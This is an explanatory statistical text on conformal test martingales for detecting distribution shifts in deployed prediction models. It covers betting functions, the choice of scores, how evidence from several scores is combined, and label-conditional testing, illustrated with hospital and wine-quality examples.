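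An alarm also does not always mean that a shift is harmful. If every error halved, coverage would rise above 90%, the p-values would move towards 1, and a martingale that bets on large p-values would grow. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out more generally that conformal martingales do not reliably separate harmful shifts from benign ones. In its simulations, a large fraction of the martingales also failed to detect harmful label shifts that began at the start of monitoring or soon after. The short record before the change is a likelier cause of these failures than unchanged scores.

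### Scores recomputed from the growing data

The arguments above assume a fixed score, such as one from a model trained before monitoring began. They also apply to online testing with a fixed score, because the scores added to the reference sample come from the same distribution as those already there. They do not cover full conformal prediction, which refits the model with each new observation and recomputes every score. Hallberg Szabadváry suggested that this might make invisible shifts harder to sustain, because data from after the change gradually alter the scores, but he called the idea speculative. His follow-up paper describes the blind spot in this case as a "moving target" and does not characterise it.

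*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) contains a partial result that points the other way. It considers a linear relationship between $X$ and $Y$ with constant normal noise, inputs that are normal but may drift or depend on each other, and a least-squares model refitted on all the data, including the newest observation. The residuals of such a model depend on the noise and on the inputs, but not on the true coefficients. The paper measures how much the distribution of the whole set of residuals changes when the newest observation trades places with an earlier one. The change, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

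$$\sqrt{8}\,\kappa\,\frac{p}{\sqrt{n+1-p}}$$

where $p$ is the number of inputs, $n$ is the number of earlier observations, and $\kappa$ measures how far the inputs are from being independent with equal variances, in which case it is 1. With two inputs, 10,000 observations and $\kappa = 1$, the bound is 0.06. The residuals can therefore be almost exchangeable when the inputs are not, and refitting the model does not prevent this.

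The bound becomes uninformative for large shifts. If the variance of the inputs grows twentyfold, $\kappa$ is at least 20 and the bound exceeds 1. The bound also applies to one prediction at a time, but a martingale bets on a whole sequence of p-values, so small departures from uniformity could add up.

A rough calculation for the move to (20, 10) suggests that refitting briefly reveals some information about the change. If only 100 observations precede the change, the first observation after it pulls the refitted line so close that its residual is typically less than half the usual size. With 10,000 earlier observations, the residual shrinks by only about 2%. As more observations arrive near the new mean, each has less influence on the line, and the residuals return to their usual size.

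## Shifts that change the scores but are missed by the bet

A martingale can miss a shift even when the score keeps all the evidence of it. Suppose again that the new discharge policy leaves the hospital's mean residual at 0 and doubles the standard deviation. The signed residual keeps the full KL divergence of 0.81, so a bettor who knew the new distribution would need about four patients to reach a wealth of 20. The Simple Jumper has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, because its linear bet reacts only to the mean of the p-values. That mean stays at 0.5 because the p-values move towards 0 and 1 in equal numbers.

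The average multiplier of the linear bet is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(p)] = 1 + e\,(\mathbb{E}[p] - 0.5)$$

When the mean p-value is 0.5, the expected multiplier is 1 for every $e$, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. For idealised p-values, the Simple Jumper's wealth is therefore still a martingale after the change, so Ville's inequality, which normally limits the probability of a false alarm, now limits the probability of detecting the change. A bettor who always uses $e = -1$ typically loses about 8% of their wealth per patient after the change, compared with 4% before, because extreme p-values make the multipliers more variable.

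Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the wrong bet can greatly delay detection. In their example the p-values gather around 0.5 after the change, with density $\tfrac12 + 3u(1-u)$. The best bet would gain about 0.027 in log-wealth per observation and reach a wealth of 20 in about 110 observations. They use the linear bet with $e = 1$, together with CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, two standard alarm rules that compare the present wealth with its earlier values. With this bet, the delay grows at least in proportion to the number of observations before the change, whereas with a good bet it would grow only with the logarithm of that number.

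### Order and dispersion

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, give a way to work out which shifts a bet can profit from. They write the bet as $1 + \lambda h(u)$. Here $u$ is the new score's position in the reference distribution, counted from the bottom (roughly $1 - p$), and $\lambda$, between −1 and 1, sets the direction and size of the stake. The function $h$, which they call a feature, has an average of zero over the interval from 0 to 1. Its contrast is its mean under the new distribution:

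$$\Delta_h = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\left[h(F_P(X))\right]$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the old and new distributions of the scores and $F_P$ is the cumulative distribution function of $P$. The contrast is the average profit per unit of stake. Without a shift it is zero. They use two features:

$$h_{\text{ord}}(u) = u - \tfrac12, \qquad h_{\text{disp}}(u) = |2u - 1| - \tfrac12$$

The order feature gives the linear bet. Its contrast is the probability that a post-change score exceeds a pre-change score, minus one half. For the signed residual under the original discharge policy, the contrast is 0.26. The dispersion feature is high at both ends of the interval and low in the middle, so contributions from the two ends add up instead of cancelling.

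If the scores change from $N(0,1)$ to $N(0,\sigma^2)$, the order contrast is 0 for every $\sigma$. The dispersion contrast follows from a geometric argument. For an observation $x$, the quantity $|2u-1|$ is the probability that a fresh draw $W$ from the old distribution lies closer to 0 than $x$ does. Writing $x$ as $\sigma Z$, with $Z$ standard normal, makes the average the probability that $|W| < \sigma|Z|$. The point $(Z, W)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the inequality holds when that direction is within an angle of $\arctan\sigma$ of the $Z$ axis, out of a possible 90 degrees. Therefore

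$$\Delta_{\text{disp}} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sigma - \frac12$$

At $\sigma = 1.5$ the angle is 56 degrees and the contrast is about 0.126.

Kuang and Xia tested the two features on three new distributions, all symmetric about 0. One was a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.5. The others were a Laplace distribution and a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, both scaled to standard deviation 1, so they have the same mean and variance as the old distribution but more observations near the centre and in the far tails.

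| New distribution | Order contrast | Dispersion contrast | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1.5 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.22 |
| Laplace, standard deviation 1 | 0 | −0.072 | 0.07 |
| Scaled t, standard deviation 1 | 0 | −0.107 | 0.19 |

Each test used 1,000 reference observations from $N(0,1)$ and up to 1,000 monitored observations from the new distribution, with an alarm at a wealth of 20. The order feature, an ordinary online martingale with a linear bet, and the fixed-reference test of Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, all had detection rates near zero on all three shifts. The dispersion feature detected all three almost every time. The data contained enough evidence for the linear methods to raise an alarm, since 1,000 observations in the normal case carry about 220 units of log wealth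 and an alarm needs 3. Shaer and colleagues say their test detects "arbitrary distribution shifts", but a linear bet can exploit only those with a non-zero order contrast.

The negative contrasts in the table mean that a bettor has to back the middle of the interval instead of the ends. Kuang and Xia's method learns the sign and size of $\lambda$ from earlier payoffs, starting from 0. (It also uses an exact formula to correct for the dependence between fixed-reference p-values.)

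A small contrast also causes long delays. For either feature, a stake of $\lambda$ gains roughly $\lambda\Delta - \lambda^2/24$ in log wealth per observation. The best stake is $12\Delta$, which gains $6\Delta^2$, so halving the contrast roughly quadruples the wait. Kuang and Xia prove a bound with this scaling, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the reference sample is large enough. The constant in their proof is at least 2,048, so the bound describes how delays scale but is far too loose to predict their length.

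### Betting on several features

A bettor who does not know which of two features will matter can put half the stake on each, as with an unknown direction, and never move money between the halves. The total wealth is an average of two martingales, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The total is always at least half of what the better bet would have reached with the whole stake, so the loss in log wealth is again at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $m$ equal accounts, the loss is at most $\log m$.

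This half-and-half mixture also detected all three symmetric shifts almost every time. It can be slower than the order feature where the order feature is the right one. Across nine shifts of a normal mean, the mixture took at most three observations longer than the order feature to reach an 80% detection rate, and it was slightly faster in two of them. The delay was larger on artificially corrupted photographs with a reference sample of only 20 clean images, where the mixture needed 40 observations and the order feature 28.

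Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, extends the Simple Jumper to more features. His Legendre Jumper replaces the straight line with shifted Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that each average zero over the interval from 0 to 1:

$$f(p) = 1 + \epsilon \tilde P_k(p), \qquad \tilde P_1(p) = 2p - 1, \qquad \tilde P_2(p) = 6p^2 - 6p + 1$$

Here $\epsilon$ takes five values from −1/2 to 1/2, and money moves between them as in the Simple Jumper, which is the case $k = 1$. When the mean p-value is 0.5, the average of $\tilde P_2$ is six times the difference between the variance of the p-values and 1/12, the variance of uniform p-values. The degree-2 bet therefore profits from a change in variance in either direction. The density in Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's example is the degree-2 bet with $\epsilon = -1/2$. Higher degrees detect skewness, kurtosis and finer patterns.

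In one simulation, the p-values followed a Beta(0.3, 0.3) distribution, which concentrates them near 0 and 1. This nearly doubles their variance, from 0.083 to 0.156, although the paper reports a decrease. The degree-1 martingale shrank, while the degree-2 martingale grew exponentially.

Hallberg Szabadváry combines degrees by multiplying their bets instead of splitting the stake among them. He tested this on 6,497 red and white wines, scoring each wine by its distance to similar wines with the same quality rating and to similar wines with different ratings. The table gives the final wealth as a power of ten after 4,898 test observations.

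| Order of the data | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degrees 1 and 2 | Degrees 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | −8.4 | −6.1 | −14.6 | −19.1 |
| Red, then white | 39.4 | 10.4 | 49.8 | 49.3 |
| White, then red | 32.4 | 5.3 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
| Original | 56.2 | 15.8 | 72.0 | 88.9 |

The column for degrees 1 and 2 is the sum of the two columns before it, apart from rounding, so multiplying bets adds both their gains and their losses. With red wines first, a half-and-half mixture would have ended at 39.1 instead of 49.8, but on the shuffled data it would have ended at −6.4 instead of −14.6. Hallberg Szabadváry calls the losses on shuffled data modest, but a martingale at 10<sup>−19</sup> must grow by 21 orders of magnitude to raise an alarm at 100.

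To limit these losses, he averages martingales with five jumping rates. The rate is the share of each account that the scheme pools and redistributes before each bet. At a rate of 1, the accounts are equal before every bet, so the bets cancel and the wealth stays at 1. The average therefore never falls below 1/5. *Enhancement of prediction algorithms by betting* (2021) describes the same averaging for the Simple Jumper. The martingale with rate 1 never grows, so it does not speed up an alarm. Those with very low rates are more useful because they lose little before a shift.

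Combining degrees also multiplies the number of accounts. With five values of $\epsilon$ per degree, four degrees need 625 accounts, and the account that does best after a change gets only 1/625 of the redistributed money. Hallberg Szabadváry avoids this by running a separate jumper for each degree and multiplying their average bets. Three degrees then need 15 accounts instead of 125, and the final wealth is almost the same. The table shows the version with separate jumpers.

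The extra degrees matter less for the time to an alarm. In a second test, a model trained on white wines was applied to red ones, and the martingale used the model's absolute errors. With degrees 1 and 2, the median delay was 83 observations at a threshold of 100 and 141 at a threshold of one million. With degree 1 alone, it was 86 and 165. The absolute errors mostly grew, which moves the mean p-value, so the linear bet alone achieved most of the possible gain.

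### Learning the shape of the p-values

Any fixed set of features misses some shapes. If the p-values have density $1 + \tfrac12\tilde P_3(p)$, for example, bets of degree 1 and degree 2 earn nothing on average. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, instead study a bettor who learns the shape from a running histogram. The bettor divides the interval into $J$ equal bins and, after $n$ p-values of which $N_j$ fell in bin $j$, sets the multiplier for that bin to

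$$J\,\frac{N_j + 1/2}{n + J/2}$$

The extra half-counts keep a p-value in an empty bin from wiping out the wealth. After $N$ p-values, the log wealth is at least

$$N \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{observed histogram} \,\|\, \text{uniform}) - \frac{J-1}{2}\log(N+1) - C_J$$

where $C_J$ depends only on the number of bins. The last two terms are the price of learning. If 100 p-values fall evenly into ten bins, the log wealth is −15. For the normal shift to a standard deviation of 1.5, a rough calculation gives a ten-bin bettor about 150 observations to reach a wealth of 20, compared with about 40 for someone who stakes fully on dispersion from the start. More bins can follow finer shapes but cost more to learn.

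Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use a histogram differently, to reorder the ranks. New p-values receive high ranks if they fall where recent p-values have been common. If the p-values pile up at both ends, the reordering moves both ends to the top, and a bet on large values can exploit the change. The bettor fixes the reordering before seeing the next observation, so under exchangeability the new ranks are still independent and uniform. The published schedule for adding bins is useful only for theory, because the histogram has a single bin, which reorders nothing, until the stream is about 10<sup>111</sup> observations long. The guarantee against false alarms would also hold with more bins, but the proof of fast detection relies on this schedule.

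### Telling a blind bet from a blind score

When a martingale misses a known shift, a histogram of recent p-values shows whether the problem is the score or the bet. If the histogram is flat, the score has probably removed the evidence, and no bet on single p-values will help. The p-values could still depend on one another, which a histogram does not show. If the histogram is uneven but the wealth stays low, the p-values reflect the shift and the bet is wrong for it.

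With the doubled spread, for example, about 26 of every 100 patients have a p-value in the lowest tenth of the interval, about 26 have one in the highest tenth, and about 5 have one in each of the two middle tenths. Without a shift, each tenth would get 10, give or take 3. A slope across the histogram would suggest the order feature, and a U shape or a hump would suggest dispersion. The histogram should cover only recent p-values, because many p-values from before the change would flatten it.

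The hospital could respond to the U shape by adding a dispersion bet or by switching to the absolute residual. If the residuals were symmetric about 0 before the change, the absolute residual's p-value is $1 - |2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the signed residual's p-value. A linear bet on the absolute residual is therefore the same as a dispersion bet on the signed residual. At full stake, either gains about 0.15 per patient and reaches a wealth of 20 after about 21 patients. But the absolute residual discards the sign, and with it two thirds of the evidence about the original discharge policy. A mixture of order and dispersion bets on the signed residual covers both kinds of change.

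The hospital can apply whichever remedy it picks only to patients who arrive afterwards. If it chooses a bet after seeing the histogram and then runs it over the same p-values, it is betting on results it already knows, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of a false alarm.

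## Choosing a score for the shift one expects

A better bet cannot recover evidence that the score has discarded, so the score has to suit the shift. The ideal score for a known shift is the likelihood ratio $p_1(x,y)/p_0(x,y)$ for inputs $x$ and label $y$, where 0 and 1 mark the distributions before and after the change. Factoring both densities in the same way cancels any factor the shift leaves unchanged, so the kind of shift determines which parts of an observation enter the ratio.

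| Shift | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ |
| Label shift | $p_1(y)/p_0(y)$ |
| Concept shift, same inputs | $p_1(y \mid x)/p_0(y \mid x)$ |
| Class-conditional shift, same label frequencies | $p_1(x \mid y)/p_0(x \mid y)$ |

The ideal score therefore uses only the inputs for a pure covariate shift and only the label for a pure label shift. Suppose again that the sepsis rate rises from 10% to 30%, while 80% of septic patients and 20% of the others have a fever. A score that records only whether the patient is septic keeps the full KL divergence of 0.154, and by the idealised formula a martingale needs about 20 patients to reach a wealth of 20. A score that records only whether the patient has a fever keeps 0.035, so the martingale needs about 87 patients.

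### What the common scores detect

Hospitals rarely know the densities in these ratios, so they use general-purpose scores. The signed residual $y - \hat y(x)$, where $\hat y(x)$ is the model's prediction, comes close to the ideal score when labels rise or fall by a similar amount at every input. It uses the inputs only through the prediction, so it detects a covariate shift only if the model's errors differ between the old inputs and the new ones. For example, if a model underestimates how long patients over 80 stay, the signed residuals are larger on average when more of these patients arrive, even if the length of stay at each age is unchanged.

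Residuals can also detect label shift, because the model's predictions do not fully adjust to the new label frequencies. A model that learned the old sepsis risks for patients with and without a fever would predict an average risk of 13% after the shift, while 30% of patients are septic, so the mean signed residual rises from 0 to 0.17.

Distances between inputs work the other way round. The nearest-distance score is

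$$s(x) = \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs. It rises when patients arrive who resemble nobody in the training data. Since the label plays no part, no concept shift with unchanged inputs can affect it.

The Mahalanobis distance covers both inputs and labels. It measures how far an observation $z$ lies from the old mean $\mu$, in units that allow for the old covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

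$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

For normal data it ranks observations exactly as their density does, with the least likely observations strangest. With one input and one label, its square splits into two parts:

$$d^2 = \left(\frac{x-\mu_X}{\sigma_X}\right)^2 + R^2$$

where $R$ is the standardised residual. The conditional-density score keeps only the second part, which is why it missed the move of the means from (0, 0) to (20, 10). That move raises the average of the first part from 1 to 401, and Hallberg Szabadváry suggests the Mahalanobis distance as a simple score that reveals it.

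The extra coverage makes other shifts slower to detect. If the new discharge policy raises the mean residual by 1 and doesn't change the input, the first part of $d^2$ only adds noise. A rough numerical calculation gives a KL divergence of 0.10 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.163 for the absolute residual and 0.5 for the signed residual, so the waits are about 31, 18 and 6 patients. The distance also misses some shifts entirely. If the hospital starts to admit only patients whose input is above average, the distribution of $d$ doesn't change, because a normal distribution is symmetric about its mean. The distribution of the residuals doesn't change either, although the KL divergence of this covariate shift is 0.69.

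Distances between the raw pixels of images mean little, so monitors usually compute distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise each image. *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale* (Dong, Bresson and Boström, 2025) runs martingales on embeddings and adds gradient-based features to make the test more sensitive to adversarial examples.

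Another family of scores compares each labelled observation with its neighbours. One such score, used for handwritten digits, divides the distance to neighbours with the same label by the distance to neighbours with a different label. It rises when labels stop agreeing with those of similar images.

A classifier trained to separate old data from new gives the most direct approximation to the likelihood ratio. Let $g(z)$ be its estimate of the probability that observation $z$ is new. If it trained on $n_0$ old and $n_1$ new observations and its probabilities are accurate, then

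$$\frac{g(z)}{1-g(z)} = \frac{n_1}{n_0}\cdot\frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}$$

The factor $n_1/n_0$ is the same for every observation, so $g$ ranks observations exactly as the likelihood ratio does. New observations are hard to find before the shift happens. A hospital that expects a new discharge policy might borrow records from one that already has it. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) estimates the two densities separately, by smoothing the data, and uses their ratio as the score. It proves that the power of the resulting p-value converges to that of the p-value computed with the true ratio.

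| Score | Covariate shift | Concept shift, same inputs | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed residual | Only if errors vary with the inputs | Yes; a change in spread alone needs a dispersion bet | Yes, if predictions lag behind the new frequencies |
| Absolute residual | Only if the size of errors varies with the inputs | Well for a change in spread, poorly for a small change in the mean | Only if errors grow or shrink |
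| Conditional distribution function $F(y \mid x)$ | No, if $F$ is exact | Yes, unless changes at different inputs cancel | Yes, because $Y$ given $X$ usually changes too |
| Distance to nearest training input | Yes, if new inputs lie further from the old ones, or nearer | No, because it doesn't use the label | Only if the classes lie at different distances |
| Mahalanobis distance of inputs and label | Yes, if inputs move away from the old mean or spread out | Yes, but the inputs add noise | Only if observations move outwards or inwards |
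| Same-label to different-label distance ratio | Only if the new inputs lie where classes are closer together or further apart | Yes, because labels disagree with those of neighbours | Only if some classes have stranger members than others |
| Classifier of old against new pairs | Yes, if its training examples contain the shift | Same condition | Same condition |

The table has no column for class-conditional shift because the first two columns cover it. Such a shift always changes the inputs, the labels given the inputs, or both. When it changes both, the two effects can partly cancel in a single score.

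### Early scores from support vector machines

In 2005, Shen-Shyang Ho proposed using martingales to find changes in labelled data streams. Ho and Wechsler (2012), in *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream*, take the score from a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from both. Training gives each observation a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how strongly the observation constrains the boundary. The multiplier is zero for observations outside the margin on their own side, and it reaches a maximum (10 in their experiments) for those inside the margin or on the wrong side. They use either this multiplier or the distance from the boundary as the score, and they update the machine with every new observation.

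With the multiplier as the score, the test misses a covariate shift if the new inputs lie well inside their own classes, because they all score zero. If the true boundary moves, many new observations fall on the wrong side of the old one and get high scores. Ho and Wechsler say that the test works well only if the classifier is reasonably accurate. A poor classifier already gives many old observations the maximum score, so the new ones would only tie with them.

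The betting function is $0.92\,p^{-0.08}$, which makes a profit when the p-value is below 0.353. In one test, 14,800 observations alternated between two artificial distributions, with 15 changes. At a threshold of 10, the martingale detected 14 of the changes, each within 54 observations, and raised four false alarms. Another stream contained three handwritten digits at a time, and the set changed three times. The delays were 45, 99 and 62 images, with one false alarm. That stream needed three support vector machines, each separating one digit from the other two, and the test raised an alarm when any of their three martingales crossed the threshold. The bound on the chance of a false alarm is then three times as high as for one martingale.

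### Residuals and distances on wine data

Vovk and colleagues compare several of these scores on the Wine Quality dataset, which contains 4,898 white wines and 1,599 red ones. Each wine has eleven chemical measurements and a quality mark from 0 to 10 as its label. They train the models on white wines and then apply them to red ones.

In the first experiment, Vovk and colleagues set aside 1,599 white wines and split the other 3,299 into three parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other two, then ran a Simple Jumper martingale over that part followed by either the reserved white wines or the red ones. On white wines, the martingales only lost capital. On red wines, with the signed residuals of a random forest as the score, all three reached about 10<sup>70</sup>. The plots for the other scores run up to roughly 10<sup>39</sup> for the absolute residual, 10<sup>161</sup> for the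 distance to the nearest training wine, and 10<sup>20</sup> for $F(y)$, the share of the forest's 100 trees whose prediction is at most the true mark.

The second experiment measured delays over 1,000 random samples. Each used 1,000 white wines for training. The martingale then ran on another 1,000 white wines, followed by 1,000 red wines. The table gives the median number of red wines before the wealth reached 100.

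| Model | Signed residual | Absolute residual |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 70 | 222 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92 | 192 |
| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

The nearest-distance score, which needs no predictions, had a median delay of 29, and the middle half of its delays lay between 26 and 32. The random forest's $F(y)$ had a median delay of 199 and raised alarms slightly earlier than the forest's absolute residual, even though its wealth grew less in the first experiment. With the absolute residuals of support vector regression, at least a quarter of the runs never raised an alarm.

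For every model, the signed residual detected the shift faster than the absolute one, by a factor between 1.6 and 4.6. This fits the theory if the models misjudge red wines mostly in one direction, since the absolute residual discards that direction. $F(y)$ probably did poorly in the first experiment because of ties. When a mark lies above the predictions of all 100 trees, $F(y)$ is 1 no matter how far above, and random tie-breaking ignores that distance.

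The nearest-distance score succeeded largely because red and white wines differ chemically, so the inputs change a great deal. It would have stayed unchanged if the tasters had instead become stricter about the same wines. Its alarm also doesn't mean that the predictions have got worse. Vovk and colleagues point out that residual scores miss a covariate shift if the model still predicts well, and they consider this sensible because such a model needs no retraining. The perceptron lost the most accuracy on red wines, and its signed residuals gave the fastest martingale growth of any residual score.

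### Learning the score while monitoring

A monitor that doesn't know what shift to expect can try to learn the score from the stream, but this can easily create false alarms. In an extreme example from Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the score is 0 if a value is among the past observations and 1 if it is new. With continuous data, no value repeats, so every past observation scores 0 and the newest scores 1. The $n$-th p-value is therefore below $1/n$. The linear bet with $e = -1$ then multiplies wealth by nearly 1.5 each time and typically reaches 100 after about 15 observations, even though there is no shift.

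The score is flawed because it treats the newest observation differently from the ones it is ranked against, even though it uses only past observations. Ordinary scores can have the same flaw. If a hospital scores patients by their distance to the nearest training patient and also uses the training patients as the reference sample, each training patient is at distance zero from itself, so every new patient looks strange. A classifier that has memorised its training examples causes a milder version of the problem. Vovk and colleagues avoid it by training on one set of wines and ranking against another.

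Bhattacharyya and Ramdas avoid it with their histogram method, which reorders the ranks using only earlier p-values. Suppose the histogram of the latest block of p-values has four bins with heights 1.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6, and the new score has eight possible positions among the scores. The four middle positions move to the bottom and the two at each end move to the top. A p-value of 0.05, in the first position, moves to the fifth and becomes 0.55. After a change, the histogram approximates the likelihood ratio of the scores, so the sorted positions act as an estimated likelihood-ratio score.

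Under exchangeability, all eight positions remain equally likely because the rearrangement depends only on earlier p-values. The rule must not use other information about past observations, because each p-value is independent of the earlier p-values but not of everything in the earlier data.

This method can only rearrange the information the original score kept. Sorting positions does not change the KL divergence of the p-values, so a hospital that scores patients by age will never learn anything about the discharge policy.

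A monitor can safely learn from the observations themselves in two ways. It can use full conformal prediction, provided that the refitted score doesn't depend on the order of the data, but the constant refitting can take a lot of computation. Or it can train a classifier on the patients seen so far and then restart with an empty reference sample, ranking later patients only against each other. If the whole stream is exchangeable, the later patients are still in random order given the earlier ones, so the bettor can carry the accumulated wealth across the restart. However, the first p-values after each restart are based on comparing a patient with very few others.

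### Covering several shifts at once

A hospital may worry about both a new discharge policy and a change in the age of its patients. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a detector with two scores, one on encoded inputs for covariate shift and another that takes the label into account for concept shift. Several scores can be used together in three main ways.

The first option is to merge the scores into one. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests a weighted average, and reports that mixing the conditional density with the Mahalanobis distance reveals the move to (20, 10). A merged score gives a single stream of p-values and keeps the usual false-alarm guarantee, but every irrelevant score adds noise. Suppose the hospital adds the signed residual to a standardised age that is independent of it. After the discharge policy, the sum has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the KL divergence is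 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the residual alone. With ten such scores it is 0.05. Changes in different scores can also cancel. If the mean age falls by one standard deviation while the mean residual rises by one, the sum has the same distribution as before.

The second way is to run a separate martingale on each score and average their wealth. Because wealth is never negative, the average of $k$ martingales is at least the best one divided by $k$. Averaging therefore lowers log wealth by at most $\log k$ relative to the best martingale, however long monitoring lasts, whereas merging ten scores makes the evidence from every patient ten times weaker.

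The third way is to test each martingale separately against a higher threshold. To keep the total false-alarm chance at 5%, each of $k$ martingales raises an alarm at $20k$. Without a shift, each has a chance of at most $1/(20k)$ of ever reaching that threshold, so the chance that any of them does is at most 5%. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it also adds $\log k$ to the logarithm a martingale must reach. The average never raises an alarm later, because it reaches 20 by the time any one martingale reaches $20k$.

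The average would therefore be the better choice if its false-alarm guarantee were as good, but that guarantee is generally weaker. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, explain that each conformal martingale is a fair game only for someone who sees no p-values other than its own. The alarm rule for an average depends on several streams of p-values, and one stream can reveal information about another.

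For example, suppose three patients arrive in random order, with scores of 1, 2 and 3 on one scale and 1, 3 and 2 on another. If the scales disagree about which of the first two arrivals is stranger, those two must be the patients with scores of 2 and 3. The remaining patient has the lowest score on both scales, so the next p-value is certain to be above 2/3. Someone who follows both streams of p-values can bet on this and win, even though the order is random. This also happens with independent draws if the scales agree more for some kinds of patients than for others.

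Choe and Ramdas use simulated coin tosses to measure the effect of outside information. They stop a conformal martingale the first time five zeros occur in a row, a rule that depends on the tosses instead of the p-values. The tosses are independent with a fixed probability, so a valid martingale should have an average wealth of 1 when it stops. Over 10,000 runs the average was 1.39.

Without a fair game, Ville's inequality no longer applies to the average. A weaker bound remains: the average can reach 20 only if at least one martingale has reached 20, which happens with probability at most $k/20$. With ten scores, that is 50%. The actual risk is probably much smaller when the reference sample is large. An idealised p-value depends only on the newest observation, so with independent data no stream can give away anything about the next one. But this is an approximation and not a guarantee.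 (Averaging different bets on the same p-values is always safe, because all of them use the same information. Some pairs of scores are safe too: Vovk proves that a martingale on labels and one on scores within each class remain fair to someone who sees both.)

Choe and Ramdas restore the guarantee by shrinking each martingale before averaging. They replace its wealth with

$$\frac{m - 1 - \log m}{(\log m)^2}$$

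where $m$ is the highest wealth it has reached so far. A maximum of 100 shrinks to about 4.5. The table compares the methods for the discharge policy, when only the signed residual responds and the other scores are independent of it. It gives the idealised number of patients before an alarm at the 5% level.

| Method | 2 scores | 10 scores | Bound on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged score | 12 | 60 | 5% |
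| Plain average | 7 | 11 | 10% or 50%, unless the streams are jointly fair |
| Average after shrinking | 16 | 20 | 5% |
| Separate tests at $20k$ | 7 | 11 | 5% |

Separate tests are the best default for raising an alarm. Their guarantee holds however the scores depend on each other, because a threshold test remains valid when the monitor sees other information. The shrunken average is more useful for someone who wants a single measure of evidence that is valid whenever they choose to stop.

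The thresholds don't have to be equal. A hospital that mainly expects a new discharge policy could allow a 4% chance of a false alarm from the signed residual and 1% from age, with thresholds of 25 and 100. It would then detect the policy change almost as fast as with the residual alone.

The wine monitors use a similar correction because the three trained models produce three martingales. If an alarm is raised when any one of them reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 3%. Vovk and colleagues recommend waiting until two of the three have reached 100, which halves the bound to 1.5%. The bound halves because, without a shift, the expected number of martingales that ever reach 100 is at most 0.03, and a false alarm now requires at least two of them to do so.

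## Separating label shift from changes within each class

If sepsis becomes more common in winter but its symptoms stay the same, a hospital can keep its model and adjust the predicted risks. If a new strain changes the symptoms, the hospital needs to retrain the model. An ordinary conformal martingale may raise an alarm in either case. Vovk replaces it with two martingales, one for changes within a class and one for changes in the labels.

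### Ranking within the class

The first martingale ranks each new score only against scores with the same label:

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : y_i = y_n,\ s_i > s_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i : y_i = y_n,\ s_i = s_n\}}{\#\{i : y_i = y_n\}}$$

The label-conditional p-value compares a septic patient only with other septic patients, so the number of septic patients in the stream does not affect the p-value's distribution.

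A score might record only whether a patient has a fever, which is again present in 80% of septic patients and 20% of the others. At a sepsis rate of 10%, 26% of all patients have a fever, and if the hospital ranks everyone together, those patients get p-values below 0.26. When the sepsis rate rises to 30%, 38% of patients have a fever, so 38% of p-values fall below 0.26 and an ordinary martingale can grow. If the hospital instead ranks septic patients only against each other, those with a fever get p-values below 0.8. They make up 80% of the class before and after the change, so the p-values stay uniform, and the same holds in the other class.

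These p-values test a condition weaker than exchangeability. A stream is label-conditionally exchangeable if swapping observations with the same label leaves its joint distribution unchanged. The sequence of labels can follow any pattern. Vovk's example is a handwritten English text. The text is far from random, since a "u" almost always follows a "q", but the writer's "a"s may well be exchangeable, even for someone who knows the full text. Under this condition, label-conditional p-values are independent and uniform, so a martingale that bets on them keeps its false-alarm guarantee. In Vovk's example, this class-conditional martingale responds only if the letters start to look different.

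However, the labels must not depend on how earlier observations looked. If a writer repeats every illegible letter, the first of two identical letters in a row is more likely to be illegible than the second. The two letters are then not exchangeable, even if the handwriting never changes.

### A martingale for the labels

The second martingale uses ordinary p-values, but its score must be the same for all observations with the same label. In the hospital, septic patients can score 1 and everyone else 0. At a sepsis rate of 10%, random tie-breaking spreads the septic patients' p-values evenly between 0 and 0.1. If the rate rises to 30%, three times as many p-values fall in that range. The best bet then multiplies the wealth by 3 in that range and by 0.78 elsewhere. It gains 0.154 in log wealth per patient on average, which is all the evidence in the labels.

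The label martingale can also grow because of the order of labels, even when their frequencies are constant. Suppose two labels are equally common, but each label repeats the previous one 90% of the time. A histogram of the p-values would be flat, but each p-value would usually land in the same half of the interval as the one before. Betting on this pattern multiplies the wealth by 1.8 when the p-value lands in the same half and by 0.2 when it doesn't. The natural log of the wealth then grows by about 0.37 per observation on average. *Conformal testing* (2021) constructs conformal martingales for binary sequences with this kind of dependence. Its results are similar to those of an earlier method designed for the same problem.

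### Why the two martingales can be multiplied

Vovk proves in Theorem 2 that under exchangeability, the label-conditional p-values and the label p-values are jointly independent and uniform, provided the two streams break ties with independent random numbers. The proof works backwards through the data, as if all the observations were written on slips of paper, put in a bag, and drawn at random to fill the positions from last to first.

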